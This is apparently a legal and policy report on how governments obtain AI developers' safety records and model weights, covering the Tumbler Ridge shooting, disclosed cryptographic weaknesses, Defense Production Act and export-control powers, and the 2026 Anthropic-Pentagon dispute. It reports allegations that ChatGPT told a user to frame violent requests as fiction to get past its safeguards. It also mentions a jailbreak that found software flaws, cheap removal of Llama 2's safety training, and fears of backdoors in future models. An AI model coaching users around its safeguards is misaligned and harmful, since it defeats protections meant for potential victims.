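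On September 29, 2026, leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor can examine records that a company would hesitate to send to a government. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, so the public will need to know which records the auditor was allowed to see.

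### Flagged users and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Logs of flagged users are partly safety records and partly user conversations. US law mostly allows developers to report dangerous users but does not require it. The Stored Communications Act lets a company give police a conversation without a warrant if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires immediate disclosure. The main exception is child sexual abuse material, which online providers must report to a national clearinghouse once they know about it, though they don't have to search for it. In the EU, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to alert the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but it is unsettled whether a chatbot counts as such a host.

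The Tumbler Ridge shooting, the subject of the lawsuits against OpenAI, took place on February 10, 2026. OpenAI had banned the ChatGPT account of the shooter, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, in June 2025, after its systems flagged conversations about gun violence. The company considered telling the Canadian police but decided that the conversations did not meet its test for a referral, which required a credible and imminent plan to hurt someone. It contacted the police after the shooting. OpenAI later found that the shooter had opened a second account.

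Later that month, under pressure from Canadian ministers, OpenAI loosened its test for alerting the police, so that a user would no longer be expected to have discussed a target, a method and a time. It also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. It said that it would have reported the account under the new rules. Altman apologized to the town in April.

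In September, the magazine Mother Jones published what it said were details of the shooter's chats. It alleged that ChatGPT had described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and had advised the shooter to present violent requests as fiction to get around its safeguards, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). Mother Jones did not describe its sources. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, reported that the journalist was still seeking answers from the company. In December, a court ordered the release of most of the chat logs, which should let the public check these claims.

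None of the incident-reporting laws would have required OpenAI to warn the police. Eight deaths in a shooting by a person fall well short of a catastrophic risk under the California and New York laws. The EU code calls for a report within ten days when a model contributed to a death, even indirectly, so it applies only after someone has died. Only OpenAI's own policy could have prompted a warning in June 2025.

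OpenAI had a legitimate reason for its original test, because many people write violent fiction, vent anger or describe intrusive thoughts to a chatbot. If one user in 100,000 wrote something alarming each week, a service with 800 million weekly users would have 8,000 cases a week to assess, and most of those people would never hurt anyone. A police visit can itself be dangerous, especially for someone in a mental health crisis, and people who fear a visit may stop asking for help.

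But that argument is weaker for an account that OpenAI considered serious enough to ban. A ban without a referral may be the worst option in such a case, because the user can open another account while the police know nothing. When a developer bans someone for planning violence, a trained person should decide the same day whether to call the police and should record the reasons, because a court or regulator may later ask why nobody called. The record should contain only the relevant conversations, since a referral does not justify handing over a user's entire history.

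### The cryptographic weaknesses

AI developers increasingly discover flaws in other people's systems while testing their own models. In late 2026, two such discoveries became public within a week, and many people confused the two.

On November 30, Anthropic published a theoretical attack, found by its unreleased models, on encryption standards designed to withstand future quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). On December 2, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed other discoveries, which affected encryption already in use. The agencies said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The same day, the National Security Agency urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant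 encryption.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, did not identify the affected standards, and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

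No incident-reporting law clearly required the companies to tell the government. Their models had found a weakness during testing, which is different from causing harm, and the models were not yet on sale. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the companies' conduct to their commitments in the White House accord.

The companies had good reason to withhold their methods. A researcher who finds a software bug usually tells the maker privately and publishes after it is fixed. No single maker can quickly patch a flaw in the mathematics behind a widely used standard, so thousands of organizations have to replace the standard before publication is safe. Naming the standard could also be risky, because a rival developer with a capable model would know where to look.

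But the secrecy did harm. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’* (Johnson, 2026) describes how the lack of detail fed rumors that common encryption had failed completely and that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Bitcoin's price plunged. Security staff who did not know which standards were affected could not decide which systems to replace first. And because the companies withheld the dates, outsiders cannot check whether they reported the weaknesses promptly.

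It also matters who receives a record. The NSA protects American communications, but it also breaks other countries' codes, so it could benefit from a weakness that stays secret. The FBI faced a similar conflict in 2016, when it declined to tell Apple how its contractor had opened Farook's phone, saying that it had not bought the technical details. A developer that reports a flaw to the government should therefore agree with it on a date for telling the people who rely on the affected system, and should be ready to warn them itself if the government keeps delaying.

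### What secrecy should protect

Trade secrets are a good reason to keep evaluation details from competitors but a weak reason to keep them from a regulator. California and New York exempt incident reports and internal-use risk summaries from their public records laws, and the EU's AI Act requires officials to protect confidential business information. The companies that signed the EU code have accepted that the AI Office will see much more than the public does.

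Dangerous detail is a better reason to withhold records, and it applies to governments too. A test transcript that shows how to make a pathogen is as useful to a thief who takes it from a regulator as to one who takes it from the developer. Officials usually need to know how a developer tested the model, how the model scored and whether the safeguards worked. They may need to read the worst transcripts to check the scoring, but they can do that at the developer's office or through a system that does not let them keep copies. The EU code allows a "sufficiently secure channel," and a developer should use one for this material.

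California's attorney general or emergency office may pass incident reports to the federal government after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. New York's office may pass them to other government bodies at its discretion. A report written to help a regulator understand a failure could therefore reach a prosecutor. To protect users' privacy, developers should leave names and conversations out of incident reports unless the regulator needs them, so that police who want them must get a warrant.

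The strongest argument for access is that a developer has a financial interest in deciding that its own model is safe. It chooses which tests to run, which results to summarize and what to black out. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to stop safety staff from reporting a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general or a federal authority, so some disclosure doesn't depend on the developer's choices. But an employee may not know about every test, and may reasonably fear for their career despite the law. A regulator that can read the full results can catch problems that a summary hides, if its staff can understand them. The chairs who drafted the EU code's safety chapter doubted that the AI Office had enough such staff, and in 2025 they urged it to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

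## Which legal powers reach model weights

Regulators can read a developer's test results without holding the model, but a government sometimes wants more. An agency might want a copy of the weights, or only to run the model on the developer's machines. It might want the developer to retrain the model to answer requests it now refuses, or to stop offering it. No US statute gives officials a general power to demand an AI developer's weights, so they would have to rely on laws Congress wrote for other purposes. The table shows what officials could plausibly obtain under each of these laws and under the EU's AI Act.

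| Power | A copy of the weights | Use of the model | A changed model | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search warrant or subpoena | Yes, as evidence | Only to examine the evidence | No | No |
| Civil discovery | Usually inspection only | Tests for the lawsuit | No | No, but a settlement or judgment might require it |
| All Writs Act | Only in support of another court order | Only in support of another court order | Untested | Unlikely |
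| Defense Production Act, Title I | Doubtful if the developer never supplies weights | Yes, for services it already sells | Doubtful | Untested |
| Defense Production Act, Title VII | Untested | No | No | No |
| Emergency economic powers | No, for an American company | No | No | For foreign customers |
| Export controls | No | No | Only as a condition of a license | Yes |
| Eminent domain | Yes, if a statute allows it and the government pays | Yes, on the same terms | No | No |
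| EU AI Act | Unclear | Yes, for evaluation | Yes, to reduce a serious risk | Yes |

### Warrants, subpoenas and lawsuits

To get weights with a search warrant, investigators must show probable cause to believe that the files are evidence of a crime, or were stolen or used in one. The developer need not be a suspect. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a police search of a student newspaper for photographs of people who had attacked officers. Weights could be evidence if an employee had stolen them for a foreign competitor, or if the developer had illegally sent them abroad. Agents could then copy the files, but the warrant would not entitle them to use the model for military work.

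A grand jury can subpoena files without probable cause, and a judge will rarely cancel its subpoena for irrelevance, but can cancel one that is unreasonable or oppressive. A subpoena for model weights could well qualify, since they are a developer's most valuable asset and investigators who want to know how a model behaves can usually test it on the developer's machines.

In civil lawsuits, each side can request relevant material from the other, in proportion to the needs of the case. Judges can issue protective orders that limit who sees a trade secret and how. In software cases, the opposing experts often read source code on a computer with no internet connection. Experts for the newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright searched its training data on machines that OpenAI provided. A judge would probably handle weights the same way, and a government agency that sued a developer would face the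 same limits.

An agency that settles or wins a case can also get a model deleted. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, reached a settlement requiring the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models built with its users' pictures. Deletion removes a model from use without giving the government a copy.

The All Writs Act gives the government little additional power over AI models, because a court can use it only to support another order, such as a warrant. A military agency with no court case could not use it to obtain a model. In a criminal investigation, prosecutors could ask a judge to make the developer alter its model. The developer would object, as Apple did, that it is too far removed from the crime, that the work is too burdensome and that the government has not shown it needs the help.

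### What Title I of the Defense Production Act allows

Congress wrote the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to let the president direct private industry for national defense. Its powers to compel companies are in Title I. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, explained them in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* in February 2026, when the Pentagon was threatening to use the act against the company. He distinguishes the routine power to have government orders filled before other customers' orders from much broader powers that courts have rarely examined.

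Under the priority power, the government can require a company to fill its orders before anyone else's. It regularly uses this power for military purchases, including software. LawAI explains that these orders are rated either DO or DX, and that DX orders take precedence over DO orders, which take precedence over ordinary ones. If an AI developer were short of computing capacity, it would have to process the government's requests first. This power is the least controversial because the government would be using the same service as other customers.

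Title I also lets the president make a company accept a contract it can perform. He can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense. During the Korean War, officials used these powers to ration metals such as copper and aluminum between military and civilian buyers.

There are few modern precedents. According to Rozenshtein, the Trump and Biden administrations used the broader powers to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic, while LawAI says that nobody has used the allocation power since the Cold War. Rozenshtein is right about at least one case, because the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) invoked the allocation power in April 2020 to keep scarce masks and gloves in the United States. But keeping protective equipment in the country is very different from making a company hand over its main trade secret.

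### Refusing an order for something the company does not supply

A developer that sells access over the internet and never gives customers the weights can defend itself with 15 C.F.R. 700.13(c), a federal regulation that lets companies reject a priority order for an item they do not supply or a service they do not perform. The defense is weaker if the developer already installs copies on customers' own computers, because the government could then argue that it is ordering an existing product. The Commerce Department can also override the regulation.

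If it did, a court would have to decide whether the act itself covers products that a company does not make. FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have said that it does. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, replies that Congress should have said so clearly if it wanted the president to have that power. The major questions doctrine supports Baker, because it makes courts doubt that Congress has given the executive branch a power of vast economic or political importance unless the statute clearly does so. The Supreme Court had recently relied on the doctrine in striking down most of President Trump's emergency tariffs.

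The government can answer that the Defense Production Act, unlike the tariff statute, is explicitly about compelling industry. That is a good answer to a company that denies the act covers AI at all, but a less convincing one to Baker, because a clear power to redirect steel does not settle whether officials can order a steelmaker to build something new.

Under the act, the president must also make two findings before using Title I to control how a material is distributed to civilians: that the material is scarce and critical, and that the government cannot meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Chips can be scarce, but weights are harder to call scarce because a developer can provide a copy and keep its own.

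A company that willfully disobeys a Title I order commits a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison. Rozenshtein expects a developer to comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order, which the court can do within days. That works for an order to provide a service, because the developer can stop providing it if it wins, but it works badly for an order to hand over weights. A judge can order officials to delete their copies, but nobody can easily check that every copy is gone, so a developer in that position should go to court before the delivery date.

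### Usage restrictions and forced retraining

The government may already have access to a model and object to the conditions attached to it. Rozenshtein considers two demands it could make.

In the first, officials want the same model without the developer's usage restrictions. They would argue that the product is unchanged because the weights and capabilities are the same, and that the allocation power lets the president set conditions. The developer would reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it does not sell an unrestricted version to anyone. The regulation on rejecting orders also lets a company turn away a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, again unless Commerce overrides it. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the act applies to AI, thinks neither side would win easily. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power favors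 the government, which seems right because the developer would not have to build anything.

In the second, officials want the developer to retrain the model so that it no longer refuses certain requests. Rozenshtein considers the FBI's demand on Apple the closest comparison, since the FBI also wanted a company to build something at odds with its own product. But the government would have a stronger legal basis than it had against Apple. Unlike the All Writs Act, which only fills gaps in other laws, the Defense Production Act expressly gives the government power to compel production. Its definition of "services" includes developing critical technology, and officials could argue that this covers retraining.

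An AI developer could still use some of Apple's arguments. Judge Orenstein refused the Brooklyn order mainly because he thought Congress had chosen not to grant the power to compel Apple's help. An AI developer could not argue that Congress has withheld the power of compulsion in general, but it could argue that Congress has withheld the power to make a company create a new product. A retrained model looks much more like a new product than the same model under a different contract. The developer would also have a better free speech argument than Apple had, because retraining changes what the model tells people. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some decisions about what an algorithm shows people are protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends.

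Officials could use Title I more aggressively to limit AI development. LawAI describes how they could give scarce chips only to developers that met safety requirements, or order other developers to prioritize different work. It considers this unlikely because no administration has used the act so aggressively.

### What Title VII allows

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, part of Title VII, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when he considers it necessary to administer the act. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, relied on this power. Developers had to report their training plans, safety test results, who owned and held the weights of their most capable models, and how they protected those weights. The order did not require them to hand over the weights themselves.

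Officials could argue that section 705 lets them demand a copy of a model's weights, since it also lets them inspect a company's property. But the Commerce Department has mostly used the section to survey industries that supply the military, and its last survey of the AI industry was in 1994. LawAI found even the 2023 reporting requirement unusual, because it was continuous while earlier surveys had been one-time. A developer could reasonably argue that officials who need to understand a model can ask questions and watch tests without taking a copy.

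Republican politicians called the 2023 requirement an overreach, and some critics argued that the act covers production and does not allow restrictions. LawAI considers the critics' legal arguments weak. The 2023 order gives a future administration a fairly good precedent for demanding records about weights, but a much weaker one for taking them.

### Whether the act is still in force

In early December 2026, the Defense Production Act was still in force but days from expiring. It had lapsed from October to November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress revived it and then, in December 2025, extended it to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. A temporary spending law then moved the expiration date to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). Trump signed that law on September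 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

Title I and section 705 will expire on December 11 unless Congress extends them again. A few provisions never expire, including those on voluntary agreements between companies and on reviews of foreign investment, but none of them lets officials order a developer to supply a model.

A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the act to September 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). It would also let the president use the Title I priority powers only to address a national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency that the government had formally declared. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but by August no senator had introduced a matching one. The new condition might not protect developers much, since the president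 declares national emergencies himself, but it would at least require a public declaration before officials could threaten a company with Title I.

### Taking weights and paying for them

Under eminent domain, a government can take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation. The president cannot do this alone. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

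The original Defense Production Act allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. An older power survives in the Military Selective Service Act. If a company refuses a compulsory order for articles that Congress has authorized for the armed forces, the president can take over its plant and pay for using it. No court has decided whether a data center is such a plant, or whether a model is such an article. Congress could settle both questions by passing a law.

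Developers would probably respond that weights are trade secrets and that forced disclosure takes their property. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains why developers depend on trade secret law. A mathematical process produces the weights, so they probably lack the human author that copyright requires, and patents rarely fit the many small improvements behind a good model. A trade secret that becomes public permanently loses its legal protection.

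In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets count as property under the Fifth Amendment. Pesticide makers had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data while a statute promised to keep it secret. The Court held that the agency could not use the data to approve competitors' products without paying. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette ingredients. One of the two judges in the majority thought that publication destroyed the whole value of the secret. The other applied a more flexible test, which weighs the loss of value, what investors could reasonably expect and the character of the government's action.

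Elon Musk's company xAI tried this argument against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish general information about their training data, such as its sources and owners. On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any trade secret. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and the appeal was still pending in June. The ruling gives the government little help in obtaining weights, because it depended on the required disclosures being general.

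The takings objection is also limited, because the Constitution allows the government to take property if it pays. Judges will rarely stop a taking when the company can sue for payment afterward, as it usually can against the federal government. Musser adds that courts sometimes excuse the government from paying in an emergency. A developer's claim would also be weaker if a statute demanded weights as a condition of selling a model and never promised to keep them secret, although some scholars think the government cannot legally impose such a condition.

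The size of the loss would depend on what officials did with the weights. If they tested the model on a secure machine and then deleted their copy, the weights would stay secret and the developer would have lost little. If they ran the model for years instead of paying for the service, or gave it to a competitor, the developer would have a strong claim.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president declare an emergency over a threat from abroad and then block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. A president could use it to stop an American developer from serving customers in a particular country. The act exempts publications and other informational materials, so the developer could argue that a model's answers are exempt.

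The International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the president take an American company's weights. Its confiscation clause applies only to foreigners who took part in an attack on the United States or in hostilities against it. The Supreme Court also struck down tariffs imposed under the act, so judges may be wary of another ambitious use of it.

### How export controls shut down two models

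The government's most effective power over model weights so far did not require it to have a copy. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a government license before any foreign national could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The requirement covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

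The Commerce Department administers export controls under a 2018 statute. LawAI explains that "export" can include showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. The department can also privately notify a company by letter that it needs a license. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the department has often sent such letters to American companies that sell chips to China. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the June order unprecedented because it applied rules about transferring technology to the mere use of a model.

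According to an essay published by the Harvard Law Review, the letter cited a rule on military intelligence work by users from certain countries, including China and Russia, yet it restricted foreigners of every nationality. The letter also cited a provision for temporary controls on emerging technology, which fits better. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal authority plausible and the facts murky.

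The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on an exemption for published software. That would have been difficult because LawAI describes published software as software the public can obtain and redistribute without restriction, and Anthropic had sold access to its models without releasing the weights. A developer that publishes its weights would have a much better claim to the exemption, but it could not recall copies people had downloaded.

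Anthropic believed that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that could help someone find software flaws. It said the technique had found only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. If the government had evidence of a serious danger, it had a legitimate interest in acting quickly, since every hour of access could help an attacker. But it did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not judge whether it had any. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models if a statute sets a fair and transparent process.

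Tech Policy Press reported that after about two weeks, Commerce allowed listed organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos again. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30 after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that export controls work only where goods pass through a physical chokepoint, which software lacks. That argument is persuasive for weights that people can download, but it does not fit a model that runs only in data centers the developer controls, because the developer can turn it off, as Anthropic did the same evening. A developer that had made itself unable to copy its own weights would have been just as exposed to export controls.

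Such an order is also hard to challenge because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 statute from the law that ordinarily lets courts review federal agencies' decisions. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their authority or violated the Constitution, but it may not be able to win by showing that they weighed the evidence badly.

### Laws written for AI models

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself, so the EU does not have to adapt an older law. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing, and it may first discuss with the developer how to provide access. A developer that refuses access risks the same fines as one that withholds information.

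Article 93 also lets the Commission tell a developer to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The EU can therefore achieve what the Commerce Department did in June, under a law that explicitly covers such models and requires the Commission to give its reasons when it asks for access. The act does not say whether the Commission can demand a copy of the weights.

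A US Senate bill would require developers of the most advanced AI models to give the government their model weights on request. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would also require them to hand over code and training data on request and to join a testing program at the Department of Energy. A developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill went to the Senate commerce committee and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

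An earlier, narrower proposal, the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2021, would have stopped companies from using trade secrecy to withhold information about algorithms that prosecutors relied on in criminal cases. There was good reason to require this access, because a defendant may be unable to challenge evidence without knowing how a program produced it. The government has a weaker reason to demand model weights for testing, which it can mostly do without a copy.

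### What a copy is worth

A government that obtained the weights would also need computers, software and engineers to run them, which it could probably get. Agencies already rent computing power from large cloud companies, and the priority power could put their orders ahead of other customers'. Running a finished model takes far fewer specialists than training a new one.

A copy of the weights obtained by the government would soon be outdated. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a blog post by jhallard, who worked on the technical side of an AI lab, imagines the government forcing its way into a developer step by step. Within three months, competitors have overtaken the model it obtained. The government then compels the developer to train a newer one, senior researchers resign, customers leave, and the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind. The post is a thought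 experiment that assumes the staff would resist. Still, researchers in California can easily move to a competitor, and the best ones are often wealthy enough to quit.

That argument is stronger against taking over a company than against taking one copy of a model for one purpose. An intelligence agency might need a model for only a few weeks, to search an adversary's software for flaws or to ask classified questions about weapons without the developer seeing the questions. A copy that will be out of date in a year is good enough for either task.

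In jhallard's scenario, the government also discovers that the model refuses some military requests. These refusals come from the model's training, so changing the contract would not remove them, but a government with its own copy of the weights might be able to. In 2023, Gade, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a version of Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, for less than $200. Doing this to a larger model would cost more, but officials might not need the developer's help. If the government had the weights, it could therefore avoid having to win its hardest legal argument, that it can force a company to retrain its model.

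A developer that installs its model on isolated machines in a government building can keep replacing the model with newer versions, an advantage that a seized copy lacks.

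## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had already installed models in the Pentagon's national security systems when their dispute began in early 2026. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted the company to drop two usage restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to bar it from all federal work. Nobody asked Anthropic for its weights, but like Apple in 2016, it was an American company openly refusing its government. Two federal courts have since ruled on the government's response.

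### From negotiation to blacklist

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). From March 2025 they also had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it made an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare," in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

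In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a promise to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up all but two of them. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, exchanged polite emails and draft contract terms from December to March. The tone was sharper in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and news reports quoted Hegseth rejecting models "that won't allow you to fight wars."

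Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would label it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. On February 26, Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

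The government carried out only the threat to label the company. On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to apply the label, and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "we are very close here." On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

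### What each side argued

Hegseth mainly argued that the president and the public decide how the armed forces act, "not unelected tech executives." Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, and a supplier that adds its own limits makes policy that no voter can change. Hegseth told Amodei on February 24 that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that the Pentagon had other suppliers that had never raised them and would never have a veto.

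For example, Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two restrictions. Anthropic had offered this as flexibility, but a commander can hardly plan an operation that depends on calling a supplier for an exception.

Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the incident made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the label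 that the company did not object to that use.

NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either prohibited purpose. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions would therefore not hinder the military's plans. Hegseth objected anyway because he thought accepting the restrictions would give a company power over military operations.

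Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions." He objected to autonomous weapons because Anthropic, having trained and tested Claude, did not think it could reliably do a job in which mistakes could be so grave. He told Michael in January that the restrictions came from knowing how these models behave and fail, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the military runs its operations. This argument deserved weight because a maker often knows a new product's weaknesses better than its buyers do. But it is a reason to wait and test, and it will weaken as models improve.

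Anthropic made two arguments about surveillance. The first was that Claude might be unreliable and collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The second was that AI allows surveillance that existing law "was not written to address." For example, agencies may lawfully hold far more records than their staff could read, and a model could read and combine all of them. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would not prevent that. The Pentagon's best answer is that Congress, rather than a supplier, should update the law.

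Anthropic also argued that the Pentagon could easily end the dispute by switching suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do so. In May, Anthropic's lawyer told an appeals court that the government could simply stop buying the model instead of damaging the company's reputation, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

### Who controlled the installed copy

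The government's entire rationale for the label was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote on March 2, after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations," and that the Pentagon would be running a black box that might contain backdoors.

Anthropic answered with sworn declarations from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. Ramasamy said that Anthropic's role ended once it had provided the model to the Pentagon or a main defense contractor. The company could not see what military users typed. Claude Gov had a monitoring tool that scored each prompt for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not block anything.

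Anthropic also could not alter the installed model or shut it down. Engineers can patch ordinary software, but Anthropic had to train a new version of Claude, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each version before installing it. The government offered no evidence against these points. The table compares the installed copy with the models Anthropic offers over the internet.

| Could Anthropic... | Copy installed for the Pentagon | Model Anthropic runs for customers |
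|---|---|---|
| Read the prompts? | No | Yes, in most cases |
| Change the model? | No, the Pentagon decided when to install a new version | Yes |
| Switch it off? | No | Yes, as it did under export controls in June 2026 |
| Enforce its usage restrictions? | Only through the contract | Yes, by detecting misuse and sometimes blocking it |

Michael dropped his most serious claim within a week. On March 17, he declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter the Pentagon's use of Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his March 24 declaration, he discussed only the risk from new versions of Claude. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern."

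The government's remaining concern was that Anthropic might secretly build harmful behavior into a future version. This is harder to dismiss because nobody can fully inspect how a model works, and testers may miss something. Lin answered that the Pentagon tested each version for its planned uses and controlled when to install it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and it offered no evidence that its tests would fail or that Anthropic had ever tried to interfere.

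Once Anthropic had installed a copy of Claude, it could sue if the Pentagon broke the contract, but it could not see the prompts and might never learn of a breach. This matters to any developer that wants to keep the ability to refuse. Limits trained into the model would still have worked. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that a commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to help fix this. But the two restrictions in this dispute were only contract terms.

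A developer in that position can still refuse to supply the next version. Refusing would give it less power if officials could copy the weights from the machines running the model and retrain it themselves. The courts did not have to consider whether the Pentagon could do so.

### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Hegseth had applied the supply chain label under two statutes, so on March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts. One statute, Section 3252 of the military procurement laws, came out of Congress's concern in 2010 about attacks on Pentagon systems. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under it.

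| | Section 3252 | 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Court | Judge Lin, federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | March 26: suspended the label and the orders Trump and Hegseth had posted | April 8: left the label in force |
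| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| What followed | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

In April, the D.C. Circuit compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon gets AI during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court agreed to decide the case quickly.

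Lin's August ruling found that Section 3252 covers covert acts such as sabotage, while Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He told Congress that no less intrusive measure would work but did not discuss any. The Pentagon's own rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did the assessment instead, while he was negotiating with the company.

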